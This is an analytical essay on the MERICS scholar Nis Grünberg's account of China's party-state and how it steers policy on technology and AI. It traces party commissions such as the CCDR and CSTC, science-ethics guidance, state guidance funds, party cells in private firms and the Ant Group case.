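# Nis Grünberg on how China's party-state governs technology and AI

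## Who Nis Grünberg is and how he describes the party-state

Nis Grünberg is a scholar of Chinese politics and a lead analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin. He studies how the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) directs the Chinese state and economy, and how Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary since 2012, has changed this. Specialists call the Chinese system a party-state, in which party bodies set direction and hold the leading posts while state bodies handle administration. Every technology company, research programme and AI service in China operates within that system.

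### From oil companies to the party leadership

Grünberg earned two degrees in China studies at Copenhagen University and a doctorate at Copenhagen Business School. He then worked as a postdoctoral fellow at the business school and at the Sino-Danish Center in Beijing, according to his biography at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a body that advises the US Congress.

His early research was on energy and state-owned enterprises (SOEs). *Revisiting Fragmented Authoritarianism in China's Central Energy Administration* (Grünberg, 2017) takes up an older theory that Chinese policy results more from bargaining among ministries and regions than from orders from the top. His doctoral thesis, *The Party-state Order* (2018), includes a case study of the China National Petroleum Corporation. The company descends from the socialist work unit, the Mao-era employer that also looked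 after its workers' daily lives, and it still has strong ties to the places where it operates. Grünberg found that such firms have two tiers, one responsible for economic development and the other for political stability, so on this view an oil company is also a party-state organisation.

In mid-2026, MERICS's *Climate and Environment* page still listed him as lead analyst, with state-party relations, elite politics and sustainable development as his fields. He has kept publishing, usually with colleagues. A long report on the party's presence in daily life came out in August 2025, and a commentary on China's new Five-Year Plan followed in 2026.

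Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, is the sole shareholder of MERICS. It supplied 66 percent of the institute's 2023 budget of about 3.5 million euros and is providing 12 million euros for 2024 to 2028. Other funders in 2023 included the foreign ministries of Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States, and the Federation of German Industries. MERICS keeps sole editorial control and refuses money from funders who want a say over its findings. Still, its readers are largely European officials and companies, and Grünberg's papers tend to end by describing what those readers should prepare for.

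### How party and state fit together

China's formal government has a cabinet (the State Council), ministries, a legislature and provincial governors. The party has its own organisation at every one of these levels. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Grünberg (2022) said that, put "somewhat simplistically", the party handles strategy and coordination while the state bureaucracy handles administration and implementation.

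The party and the state share senior officials. When Grünberg testified in January 2022, Finance Minister Liu Kun was also his ministry's party secretary. At the central bank, Yi Gang was governor and Guo Shuqing was party secretary. The bank had some independence but still had to implement party policy. Rank also matters. Several provincial party chiefs sat on the Politburo, the party's leadership body of about 25 people, while by Grünberg's account no minister did. The central commissions sit above the ministries. They are permanent party bodies of senior leaders, and each coordinates one policy field. Xi chaired at least ten of them.

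The party also reaches the grassroots through 5.2 million organisations, whose members number around 100 million, or one in eleven Chinese adults, according to *Serving the People by Controlling Them* (Grünberg, Drinhausen and Davey, 2025).

### Merger or takeover

Grünberg's central claim is that the CCP is "becoming organically integrated with" the state apparatus rather than "taking over". In a takeover, party officials would push the civil service aside and do its work themselves. Mao Zedong came close to that when he ran political life through the party and cut the administration to a bare minimum. According to Grünberg, Xi wants a capable civil service that serves the party's agenda. Ministries keep their staff and tasks, but their leaders now answer for political duties as well as administrative ones, a rule that officials know as "one post, two responsibilities".

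In the 1980s, Deng Xiaoping and other leaders advocated separating party and state. The party took a less prominent role, and a technocratic administration developed alongside the new markets. In *The Party Leads on Everything* (2019), Grünberg and Katja Drinhausen, who heads the politics and society programme at MERICS, concluded that talk of separation now belongs to the past. Their main evidence is the 2018 reorganisation, which, by the official count, reassigned or abolished the responsibilities of 1.8 million posts. The leadership merged party and state bodies that did similar work, and in every merger the party body absorbed the state body. The party's Organization Department, which manages appointments, took over the office that ran the civil service, and its Publicity Department took over the regulator of press, film and television.

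This sounds much like a takeover, and one of the paper's own headings describes the CCP as swallowing government bodies. The party absorbed the offices that decide who gets a post, what people may publish, how religious and ethnic groups organise, and whom to investigate. Finance, economic planning and the central bank stayed with the state, under leaders who were also party officials. "Merger" therefore describes the economic ministries well, but it understates what happened to the personnel office and the media regulator.

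Analysts also disagree about how separate the party and state ever were. *Managing the Mandarins*, from the New Delhi think tank ORCA, treats the separation as a fiction from the start. It says Deng sought some separation to prevent another autocracy like Mao's, but nobody doubted that the party was in charge. Before Xi, the party's discipline commission and the state's Ministry of Supervision already shared most of their staff under two names. If the separation was always a fiction, the joint anti-corruption agency created in 2018, which Grünberg and Drinhausen call a "superagency", partly formalised an existing practice. ORCA agrees that the gap has narrowed considerably under Xi. Grünberg said in 2022 that leaders had advocated separation, which does not commit him to the view that they achieved it.

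### Centralization, mobilization, control

For the party's centenary, Grünberg and Claudia Wessling edited *The CCP's Next Century* (2021), by Drinhausen, Huotari and colleagues. His introduction, *Unlocking anti-fragile China*, gives his most concise account of how the system works. He argues that the party knows its government has weak points and uses three "power tools" to address them.

Centralization means that decisions at the top serve as blueprints for everyone below, which the party calls "top-level design". For example, the Central Commission for Comprehensively Deepening Reform, a party commission under Xi, sometimes passes a policy before the State Council or a ministry has legislated it. Centralization is meant to stop ministries from working against each other and provinces from choosing which orders to follow.

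Mobilization means calling on officials, party members and ordinary residents to carry out a campaign in person. Grünberg's example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when more than 4.5 million "grid workers" helped enforce quarantine rules. A grid is a block of at most a few hundred households, and the person assigned to it settles quarrels, visits the elderly, checks for hazards and reports suspicious behaviour to the police.

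The party exercises control through inspections. Its audit and discipline teams spend weeks at a local government, a state-owned enterprise or even a ministry, examining the accounts. They look for theft, and often also for failure to carry out Xi's priorities.

The leadership hopes all this will make China what Grünberg calls "anti-fragile", a word the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb coined in 2012 for things that gain from disorder. An anti-fragile state does more than survive a financial crisis, a pandemic or a break in its technology supply chains. It comes out stronger, because it fixes the weakness that the shock exposed and exploits the weaknesses of others. Grünberg contrasts this with the common picture of China as a fragile superpower, one bad event away from collapse. He presents anti-fragility as something the CCP is attempting, and leaves open whether it will succeed.

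The pandemic is the obvious test of the anti-fragile idea, and Grünberg has assessed China's response differently over time. In 2021 he cited it as proof of how effective mass mobilisation could be. By 2025 he and his co-authors were writing that the zero-Covid policy had hit private firms and city dwellers hard, fed political disillusionment, and taken a toll on the grid workers who enforced it among their neighbours. Protests broke out in late 2022. In March 2023 the party founded the Society Work Department to build party organisations in small firms and among gig workers, and to oversee the office that receives citizens' petitions. This sequence fits the anti-fragile idea, in which a shock exposes a weakness and the party repairs it. But governments of every kind create agencies after a crisis. Showing that China gained from the shock would require evidence that the new department has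 left the party better placed than it was before the pandemic, and it is too early for that.

### Is the system Leninist?

Many political scientists would call all of this Leninist, after the disciplined, hierarchical party that Lenin built in Russia. Joseph Fewsmith, a historian of Chinese elite politics at Boston University, explained the term at the hearing where Grünberg testified. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Fewsmith (2022) says that "authoritarian" is a broader word and often suggests rule through personal ties between patrons and clients, whereas a Leninist system rests on organisation. Personal ties still matter a lot in a Leninist system, but the structure channels them. It also limits the number of rivals by fixing the number of seats at the top. When Xi emerged as heir apparent, only four members of the Central Committee met the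 age criteria, and three of those were serious contenders. The system also accepts the concentration of power, which a leader achieves by putting trusted people in charge of critical areas such as personnel, propaganda and the security forces.

Grünberg doesn't use the word in his testimony or the 2021 essay, but writes "party-state" and "authoritarian" instead. But the system he describes fits Fewsmith's definition, with a hierarchy, party secretaries in every office and appointments from above.

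The two men differ more on how much the system depends on Xi. Grünberg wrote in 2021 that the new institutionalization of party rule "is not simply about personal power" but is a long-term effort to cement a form of government. He points to a constitution that since 2018 has named party leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism, and to a mass of new regulations on party cells and officials' duties, all of which could outlast a leader. Fewsmith starts with structure but ends up giving Xi himself more weight. Asked whether Xi had reversed a trend toward institutionalization, he replied that the system had never been well institutionalized, if that means impersonal legal authority, and that it had veered toward personal rule under Xi. He attributed this largely to the state of the party before Xi, when corruption was spreading and discipline was weak.

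Grünberg and Fewsmith disagree partly because they define "institutionalization" differently. Grünberg means that posts and written rules now fix the party's hold over the state, while Fewsmith means rules that also bind the leader. China has plainly become more institutionalized in Grünberg's sense and less in Fewsmith's since 2018, when new rules tied the ministries closer to the party and China abolished the limit on presidential terms. In his testimony, Grünberg also said that Xi had successfully shaped decision-making around himself, that loyalty to Xi had become a decisive factor in top appointments, and that the anti-corruption campaign, though serious about graft, also removed rival networks. Grünberg's emphasis on institutions in 2021 was right if the commissions and regulations keep working under another leader, but if they lose their force when Xi's network does, he was describing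 Xi's personal power exercised through institutions. He and Drinhausen had identified this danger in 2019 and called it "key person risk", because each supervisor answers to the next level up and the chain ends with Xi.

### His doubts, and a forecast

Grünberg does not think that orders from Beijing are automatically carried out. He told the commission that local governments had in the past shirked or ignored central guidance on energy, the environment and infrastructure. He sees the waves of inspectors partly as a sign of weakness, since leaders who trusted the figures they received would have less need to send auditors. Fewsmith supported the same point by citing the party's 2021 resolution on its history, in which the party complains of officials who "feigned agreement or compliance and did things their own way."

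Pressure from above can also produce the opposite fault, making officials too compliant or too cautious. Grünberg and Drinhausen warned in 2019 that officials have reason to carry out even bad policy from the centre, because refusing could end their careers. Fewsmith thought by 2022 that lower-level units had become less enterprising for fear of mistakes. Neither source measures the problem, and outsiders would find it hard to do so. The problem may matter less than it seems, at least for industrial policy. In *Four key points to keep in view*, their commentary on the 2026–2030 plan, Grünberg and Davey expect some local governments and companies to miss the targets they set themselves. They add that "not all need to" meet them, because Chinese firms as a whole only have to do slightly better than their foreign competitors.

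He worries more about money. In 2021 he wrote of a "ballooning security apparatus" that takes vast and growing resources, but he gave no figure. The 2025 report gives one for a small part of it. Shunyi, a Beijing district with 1.3 million residents, had about 4,500 grid workers earning 3,200 yuan a month. Their wages came to 172.8 million yuan a year, or 133 yuan per resident. At that rate the whole country would spend about 186 billion yuan a year. This figure is extrapolated from one district, and pay varies widely, but a rough check gives a similar result, since 4.5 million grid workers on Shunyi wages would cost 173 billion yuan. Local governments, many of them short of cash, have to find that money while Beijing also asks them to spend on welfare, jobs and technology.

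Grünberg's view of whether the model can last has shifted a little. In 2021 he called its sustainability "unclear". In 2025 he and his colleagues wrote that the party's presence in neighbourhoods prevented organised opposition, and called it a source of resilience. But they also asked how long the state could keep paying for it, and whether younger people, raised in relative comfort, would respond to appeals to sacrifice.

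In 2021, Grünberg wrote that Europe should expect Xi to stay in power "unchallenged for at least one more 5-year term". The party confirmed its new leadership on 23 October 2022, according to a MERICS timeline (2025), and Xi is now in his third term. The forecast was sound but not daring, because the term limit was already gone. Fewsmith, writing a few months before the congress, also expected a third term and very probably a fourth.

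Whether Xi is "unchallenged" is harder to judge. No rival has emerged openly, but Xi has not acted as if he were at ease with his own elite. Saillofest (2026) reports in *Xi verrouille le Parti avant de briguer un quatrième mandat* that the party has sanctioned more than 100 senior officials since January 2026, and Kretschmer (2026), in *Chinas Kommunistische Partei*, describes purges as a permanent condition. Damien Ma, in the Carnegie Endowment's *The Politics of Discipline Will Define China’s 2027 “Campaign” Season* (2026), sees discipline becoming central to how the party governs itself, which is close to what Grünberg meant by control. Ma expects Xi's "discipline machine" to matter greatly in the 2027 leadership transition, when the next party congress meets and Xi is likely to seek a fourth term.

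## How party commissions steer policy, including science and technology

A Chinese ministry cannot give orders to another ministry of the same rank. When a policy needs several of them to cooperate, officials usually set up a leading small group, a committee of the agencies' heads. The chair usually outranks the members by at least half a grade, so no member can openly challenge what the group decides. Thousands of these groups exist, from Beijing down to the counties. Some handle a single event, such as the 2008 Olympics. A more recent one coordinates ministries, regulators and industry on China's carbon targets.

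In 2018 the party turned five of these leading small groups into central commissions, all chaired by Xi. In *The CCP's nerve center*, a 2021 guide to the bodies around Xi, Grünberg calls the commissions "political supra-ministries". Four of them deal with finance and the economy, national security, foreign affairs, and cybersecurity. Grünberg has studied the fifth most closely, the Central Commission for Comprehensively Deepening Reform (CCDR). It began in 2013, after the party leadership adopted a programme covering 60 areas of reform and wanted a body to push it through. Its secretariat sits inside the Central Policy Research Office, the party think tank that also drafts the leaders' speeches.

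### From work plan to new instructions

In *Xi's Control Room*, a 2022 MERICS study, Grünberg and Vincent Brussee reconstruct how a policy moves through the CCDR. Each year the commission sets its priorities in a work plan. It assigns each policy to a group of ministries and party departments, which research and draft it. The drafters appear to report regularly to the commission or one of its six subgroups and receive further guidance.

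Xi leads a meeting on the finished draft, which other central leaders and the heads of the relevant agencies attend. The meeting "deliberates and passes" the policy, and Xi gives a speech on its purpose and how officials should carry it out. The agencies then hold study sessions on the speech. Local reform commissions oversee the work and send reports to Beijing. The CCDR reviews these reports and issues new instructions, which often lead to new policies.

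Ministries treat a policy as in force once the CCDR has passed it, although a party body has no formal authority to make state law. In *The Central Commission for Deepening Reform as Policy Accelerator*, a book chapter on the same research, Grünberg and Brussee use national parks as their example. The 2013 programme called for a park system. In 2015 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, issued a pilot plan. The agency reported to the CCDR's economic subgroup while drafting plans for individual parks. The CCDR passed the national plan in July 2017, and the Central Committee and the State Council formally issued it two months later.

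Local branches vary a good deal. In 2021, the Henan province branch said it had assigned 176 key tasks to the responsible offices. The branch in Dali, a county in Shaanxi, published 24 very general items for 2020. One was to "continue to improve the business environment", which an official could report as a success without having done anything.

### What the counts can show

By mid-2022 the CCDR had met 66 times since early 2014 and considered 542 policy documents, or about eight per meeting. The Central Committee or the State Council later issued more than three quarters of the documents that became public. Grünberg and Brussee take this to confirm that the commission sits near the top of the policy process. The figures support that, because the two most authoritative bodies in the system would not issue most of a marginal commission's published documents.

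The figures are much weaker evidence of control, because a commission would produce the same totals whether it rewrote every draft or approved every draft unchanged. Researchers could tell the difference by comparing the drafts from before and after each meeting, or from a list of the ones Xi sent back, but the party publishes neither. More than three quarters of the documents contain general guidance or long-term plans, which leave the details to the implementing agencies. Grünberg and Brussee find signs that priority policies have moved faster, but their evidence is the lists that the central and local reform commissions issue about their own work. They call the leaders' actual degree of control "uncertain".

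The number of CCDR meetings is slightly uncertain. According to Trivium China's *Top policymaking body goes underground* (2025), a party history institute disclosed that the CCDR met 29 times between the party congresses of 2017 and 2022, two more than the public record showed, and had met seven times since the 2022 congress, once in secret. The two extra meetings may only reflect numbering, because the body restarted its count when it became a commission in 2018. Grünberg's totals for the end of 2021 also differ by two, with 61 in the book chapter and 63 in his congressional testimony. The slowdown after the 2022 congress, from a meeting about every two months to one about every five, is harder to attribute to numbering. Grünberg and Brussee's description of a busy commission therefore applies to the years before that congress.

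### One policy through the loop

China's guidance on research ethics, which covers AI, medicine and the life sciences, is an example of this process in technology policy. The public record documents most of the steps Grünberg and Brussee describe, though they don't discuss this guidance.

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) published a draft document on science and technology ethics in July 2021. The CCDR approved the document on 17 December at a meeting under Xi, along with others on the national market, business regulation, elite universities and private pensions. According to Xinhua's official account, *习近平主持召开中央全面深化改革委员会第二十三次会议强调* (2021), Xi named five principles for research: human wellbeing, respect for life, fairness, control of risk, and openness. Three months later, the general offices of the party's Central Committee and of the State Council issued the final text, *Opinions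 on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), which opens its second chapter with the same five principles. The *Opinions* require institutions that work in fields such as AI to set up ethics review committees, and require ministries and localities to report regularly to a national ethics commission, whose secretariat MOST runs.

The document's title also changed after the CCDR had passed it. MOST's draft and the version that went to Xi's meeting were both titled "Guiding Opinions". The published version is titled "Opinions", which its translators at Georgetown University describe as a step down in authority. This small change suggests that CCDR approval does not always settle the final form of a policy.

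Implementation took much longer than approval. In October 2022 the party group of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest research organisation, issued its own rules for carrying out the guidance (*中共中国科学院党组关于加强科技伦理治理的实施意见（试行）*, 2022). Detailed national procedures for ethics reviews followed in September 2023. According to Xinhua's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech ethics* (2023), these were meant to fix problems such as unclear responsibilities, which the 2022 text was also meant to fix. Shenzhen, the southern technology hub, adopted its plan in November 2024, almost three years after Xi's meeting (Shenzhen Municipal Government, *深圳市关于加强科技伦理治理的实施方案*, 2024). In this case the CCDR sped up only the part of the process that takes place in Beijing.

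### What centralization costs

Xi and the other Politburo members have limited time, and Grünberg and Brussee warn that the CCDR could create bottlenecks by asking them to follow policy on a vast number of issues. Ministries also spend staff time on drafting and reporting, although outsiders don't know how much. Policies that no top-level body has taken up may stall. Most commissions work in near-total secrecy. The CCDR is the most open of them, while the National Security Commission, which Grünberg and Brussee consider the most authoritative, publishes the least.

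They also expect local officials to have less room to adapt a policy or correct a bad one. In the book chapter, they add that a commission may only "transplant" implementation problems to another part of the bureaucracy.

The loop's most serious weakness is that it depends on honest reports from below. Local officials' careers depend on performance indicators, above all growth and stability, so they have a motive to make the numbers look better. In his testimony, Grünberg cited Lou Jiwei, a former finance minister, who warned that officials "accentuate the positive, and play down the negatives" when they report to Beijing. Li Keqiang, then premier, reportedly used his own measure of economic growth. The party has other channels, including internal reports by state media, but they are secret and may be distorted by the same incentives. More central control could make the problem worse, because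 officials whose promotion depends on one set of superiors have more reason to tell them what they want to hear.

Jessica Teets, a professor at Middlebury College who testified at the same hearing, gave more weight to the benefits of centralization. Teets (2022), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Jessica C. Teets*, credits it with less corruption, more uniform rules and better implementation of central policy by local governments. She thinks many officials and citizens support it for those reasons. But her research with Gao Xiang on pollution control found that local officials enforced the rules too weakly for a time and then too harshly, closing factories regardless of the jobs lost or the progress a plant had made. Before Xi, an official could win promotion with a successful local experiment. By 2022, Beijing designed and supervised most experiments itself, and morale among local officials had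 fallen.

Teets and Grünberg agree on most of this. Teets is more definite that local discretion survives wherever the centre has not set a priority. She also warns that Xi's speeches are often vague, so officials may go further than he intended in order to look loyal. An outsider therefore can't assume that a commission ordered a harsh local measure. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *CCP Decision-Making and Xi Jinping's Centralization of Authority* (2022) also found that centralization improved coordination but may have reduced flexibility, and that it weakened the ability to correct mistakes. This support is only partly independent, because the report drew on the hearing where both Teets and Grünberg had testified.

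### The 2023 reform

In March 2023 the party created the Central Science and Technology Commission (CSTC) and reorganised MOST around it. In MERICS's *China Essentials* (2023), Grünberg commented generally on Xi's control of the agenda, personnel and institutions, and his colleague Antonia Hmaidi analysed the science reform. Grünberg does not appear to have written about the CSTC himself.

*Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest early account of the CSTC. The commission replaced several leading small groups under the State Council, so responsibility for top-level design in science moved from the government to the party. It steers the reform of the research system and decides on national strategies and plans. It also sets major research projects, allocates national laboratories and other strategic resources, and promotes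 cooperation between civilian and military research.

Its main task is to run what Chinese officials call the "new-style whole-of-nation system". The government names a technology that China needs, often one that foreign sanctions could cut off, and puts one organisation in charge of a consortium that must deliver it. For example, a centre belonging to a state electronics group leads a project on gallium nitride microwave devices, a type of advanced semiconductor. The project has 21 participants, including 11 companies, only two of which are private. The CCDR passed the resolution on improving this system in September 2022, six months before the party created a separate commission to run it.

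The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) lost a lot of funding and responsibilities. Research on farming and health went to the ministries for those sectors. The industry ministry took over the country's 169 high-technology zones, which in 2020 produced 13.3 percent of GDP and accounted for 49 percent of companies' research spending. MOST also gave up four agencies that select and manage research projects, with combined science budgets of about 24 billion yuan in 2022. Almost four fifths of that money moved to the National Natural Science Foundation, which MOST still oversees indirectly, so this loss is smaller than the total suggests.

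The government had already tried in 2018 to stop the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) from running projects, under the slogan "separating athletes from referees". Naughton and colleagues infer that ministry officials kept interfering to help projects and researchers they favoured. After 2023 MOST kept national strategy, basic research policy, national laboratories and the largest projects, along with some evaluation and supervision.

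The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) also became the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission (CSTC). MOST had the specialists and had housed the office of an earlier leading small group since 2018, but rank probably mattered more. MacroPolo's *The Technocracy* (2024) points out that other central groups had ended up coordinating agencies of roughly equal standing. When MOST writes to another ministry as the commission's office, it does so with the authority of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's innermost leadership.

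Observers disagreed about whether this was a promotion for MOST. In *The Party Rules China's New Central Science and Technology Commission* (2023), The Diplomat wrote that the ministry would be "relegated" to administration, while the Chinese commentators cited by MERICS saw an upgrade. According to Qian's *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (2023), the CSTC formally reports to the Politburo and has jurisdiction over MOST. The ministry can no longer set science strategy on its own, but it has more power over other ministries than before.

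### Does the new commission fit Grünberg's model?

Xi chairs the CCDR, but the CSTC is chaired by Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and former materials researcher who was Xi's chief of staff (Goodrich 2024, *Reading the Tea Leaves on China's New Central Science and Technology Commission*). Naughton and colleagues had predicted that Xi would chair it, as had the Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States*. Ding's appointment counts against the idea that every important commission needs Xi as its chair. It is consistent with Grünberg's argument about rank, because Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee and outranks every minister. The book chapter also allows for commissions led by one of Xi's trusted deputies.

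The CSTC's working methods are quite close to the CCDR's. It seems to meet about once a quarter, has counterparts in the provinces, and receives reports from ministries twice a year on their research projects. It also signs off on policy. The policy behind the 2023 ethics procedures began under the CCDR and then passed to the new commission, which agreed to the procedures, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's notice introducing them, *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023). In 2022, Grünberg and Brussee had thought that, as far as outsiders could tell, only the CCDR signed off on policy.

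The CSTC also makes more detailed decisions than the CCDR, which mostly approves broad plans. Goodrich found that the CSTC or its office had approved a laboratory for ultra-deep oil drilling in Xinjiang, a national project on deep-earth exploration, and rules for central science funding to local governments. MacroPolo reported that the commission had already compelled the industry and environment ministries and the Chinese Academy of Engineering to adopt guidelines recognising its oversight of the main national research programme. A ministry that wants money from that programme has to follow the commission's priorities. These changes to other agencies' rules are stronger evidence of control than a count of documents, though they don't show that the research improved.

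Grünberg and Brussee's warning about transplanted problems has also proved fairly accurate. MOST is supposed to manage the whole path from laboratory to product, but the industry ministry now runs the zones where much of that work happens. Naughton and colleagues expected new conflicts between the two ministries, and by some accounts the transfer of the zones was still in dispute in 2023. When the reform came out, Hmaidi similarly argued that it could strengthen research in the most important technologies and fragment the rest. In late 2024, MacroPolo still doubted that all the agencies and companies involved would do their part.

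The CSTC is even more secretive than the CCDR. According to Zheng, in *China's new Communist Party body to drive tech self-reliance*, the first public sign that the CSTC had met was a July 2023 post on MOST's website, which went unnoticed until state media picked it up a month later. AI is one of the 16 large national projects planned up to 2030, so it falls within the commission's remit. Yet in September 2024 Goodrich found almost no public mention of the CSTC in connection with AI or semiconductors. He was nearly certain that it worked on both in private. That is plausible, but no published decision confirms it.

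Cheung (2025), one of Naughton's co-authors, thinks the system has almost returned to the party-led model that built China's nuclear weapons during the Cold War. In *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, Cheung counts about two dozen central consortia under state-owned enterprises. The comparison with the Cold War holds for the chain of command but less well for the task, because the commission that Premier Zhou Enlai led from 1962 had a handful of military goals, while the CSTC has to choose among scores of technologies, many of which private companies are already developing for profit.

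The leadership has since acknowledged some of the risks. On 30 June 2025 the Politburo reviewed regulations for all the central commissions. Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025) reports that commissions must coordinate without taking over the functions of others, and must avoid "formalism", the party's word for going through the motions. Grünberg and Brussee had raised the same worry about study sessions three years earlier. Some observers wondered whether the rules would limit Xi, but Bishop (2025), in *June Politburo meeting and study session*, thought they were more likely another way to make sure officials carry out his decisions. It is not yet clear whether the CSTC will go on approving individual laboratories, which is hard to reconcile with a role limited to coordination.

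## How the party brings technology companies into line

A central commission can give orders to a ministry, but most of China's leading technology companies are private. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei developed in a competitive market, and the party now needs them for the technologies in its plans. Grünberg uses the idea of party-state capitalism to explain how the party wins their cooperation. In such an economy, which runs largely on markets, the party steers capital and expects firms to serve political goals.

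Grünberg did not coin the term "party-state capitalism". In *China's Party-State Capitalism and International Backlash*, the political scientists Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai contrast it with the state capitalism of the 1990s and 2000s, when the government used ownership, cheap credit and industrial policy mainly to promote growth. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, they argue, China's leaders became more anxious about threats at home and abroad, and began to put political control and risk management ahead of rapid growth. The party extended its presence into firms it doesn't own and demanded political loyalty from the people who run them. The three authors apply this argument mainly to large companies in strategic sectors.

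Grünberg's chapter "Party-state capitalism under Xi", in *The CCP's Next Century* (2021), takes its central term from an earlier working paper by Pearson and her co-authors and adds a list of the party's instruments. Pearson and her co-authors stress the leaders' fear. Grünberg stresses a compatible motive, the leaders' confidence that an economy under political direction copes better with shocks than a liberal one, and that this justifies some inefficiency. At the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on CCP Decision-Making and the 20th Party Congress* (2022), he told the commissioners that Xi had drawn his belief in firm control from the collapse of the Soviet Union and from the financial crisis.

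### Money and shares

A guidance fund is a state-backed fund that invests in industries the government prioritizes. The best-known one, founded in 2014 to build a domestic semiconductor industry, had raised more than 50 billion dollars by 2021 and invested in both state and private companies. Its managers answer for their returns, but profit is not the main purpose. Beijing backs many companies, hoping that a few will achieve a breakthrough worth more than the losses on the others.

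In 2021 Grünberg reported over 1,700 such funds with about 700 billion dollars. His source, the Georgetown University research centre CSET, counted 1,741 funds in early 2020. They had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, 43 percent of their 11 trillion yuan target, so Grünberg's figure is the money actually raised. Wei and two co-authors later found a similar gap between the funds' ambitions and their results. China Daily reported 1,627 funds at the end of 2024, but that count comes from a different data provider, so it doesn't prove a decline.

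State-backed money made up over 70 percent of new private equity funds by 2023, according to Caixin Global (2025). Founders therefore have few sources of venture funding without ties to the government, which gives officials influence over a company long before it is large enough for regulators to notice.

The funds are much less effective at picking successful companies. Grünberg reported bankruptcies, misuse of money, careless investments and tens of thousands of new semiconductor companies drawn by the subsidies. The State Council has since acknowledged other faults. Its January 2025 guidelines, available in English as CSET's *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council*, aim to stop local governments from using funds to poach companies from their neighbours, and to stop officials from micromanaging investments. They also address fund managers' excessive fear of risk. This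 problem is hard to fix, because a manager who must account for every loss of public money will avoid the young, uncertain companies that the party most wants to help.

Beijing responded in December 2025 by putting up 100 billion yuan for another fund, a national venture capital fund that is supposed to reach 1 trillion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*. Much of the rest may also be public money, since Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) lists local governments and central state-owned enterprises among the intended investors. In July 2026, Chen's *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* still described a debate over how to balance risk and innovation.

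The state also buys shares in established companies. When stock prices collapsed in 2015, regulators had state funds buy shares. According to Pearson and colleagues, these funds spent more than 1.3 trillion yuan and eventually held stakes in half of all listed firms. Most such stakes are below 3 percent, and an ordinary stake of that size doesn't give the state enough votes to overrule a founder. Grünberg saw the stakes as a way for the state to absorb shocks and learn more about the private sector, while the entrepreneurs gained access to officials and sometimes tax breaks.

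### The party inside the company

Any company with three or more party members must by law set up a party group, often called a party cell. In a state-owned enterprise, the group has formal power over strategy, major investments and senior appointments. In a private firm its role is consultative, but it still gives the party a channel into the business, especially since the rules encourage groups to choose their leaders from among the managers. In 2020 Ye Qing, a vice chairman of the official business federation, proposed that private firms also set up auditing departments under their party organisations to investigate rule-breaking and watch for "unusual behavior" among employees.

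In 2021, Grünberg cited the party's count that more than 70 percent of private companies had a party group. Pearson and colleagues give 73 percent in 2018, or 1.88 million firms, including joint ventures with foreigners. *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap 2025) puts the average across sectors above 90 percent, and close to 100 percent in technology, but reports only 1.6 million party cells in private companies in 2023. It is hard to explain why the share would rise while the total fell unless the official categories differ.

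The number of party cells in a company is a poor measure of their influence. Small firms long treated them as a formality, and Grünberg thought most companies could operate freely if they obeyed the law and stayed out of politics. Alibaba had 200 cells with more than 7,000 members in 2018. Its founder, Jack Ma, belonged to the party, but he publicly attacked the country's financial regulators in 2020.

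In 2019 the city of Hangzhou took a more direct approach, posting 100 officials to 100 private firms as "government affairs representatives". The firms included the carmaker Geely and Alibaba, which has its headquarters in the city. The stated aim was to ease the companies' dealings with the authorities, and other cities soon copied the scheme. Grünberg points out that it also gave the party-state a regular source of information. He cites no case in which one of these officials changed a company's decision, and a liaison officer can just as easily tell the city government what the company wants.

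Appeals to patriotism are the party's least binding instrument. In July 2020 Xi told business leaders that they needed "patriotic sentiments", and Grünberg describes an official ideal of companies as citizens with duties to the nation. He thought this meant little more than window dressing for most companies, but large ones had to take it more seriously. MERICS's *The party state's emerging toolkit gets companies in line*, a chapter of the 2023 report *The party knows best* by his colleagues Max Zenglein and Jacob Gunter, describes firms atoning for past conduct by putting billions into funds for "common prosperity", Xi's programme for reducing inequality.

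### Ant Group and the platform crackdown

Regulation gives the party far more force than any of these, as the case of Ant Group showed in 2020. Ant, an affiliate of Alibaba, runs the payment app Alipay. By Grünberg's figures, it had about 1.7 trillion yuan in consumer loans, roughly an eighth of a market of just over 14 trillion. If those loans went bad, they could do serious damage, and the leadership had already lived through the 2015 stock crash and the collapse of two large conglomerates.

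Then Ma gave a speech accusing the regulators of a "pawnshop mentality". In November 2020, days before Ant was due to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, the authorities halted the sale. Tighter rules on financial technology and monopolies followed. Grünberg says they came with a demand for a pledge of allegiance, and concludes that "industry regulation and political control are two sides of one coin". The intervention reduced a financial risk and also taught a powerful company to defer to the party.

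The loan figures show that Ant was large, but the danger it posed also depended on how many borrowers would default and who would bear the losses, which Grünberg doesn't estimate. The evidence for a political motive is largely the timing, though Pearson and colleagues also attribute the halt partly to Xi's displeasure at the speech. Another possible explanation comes from a Wall Street Journal report, cited in Grünberg's notes, that the authorities acted after investigating who stood to gain from the listing.

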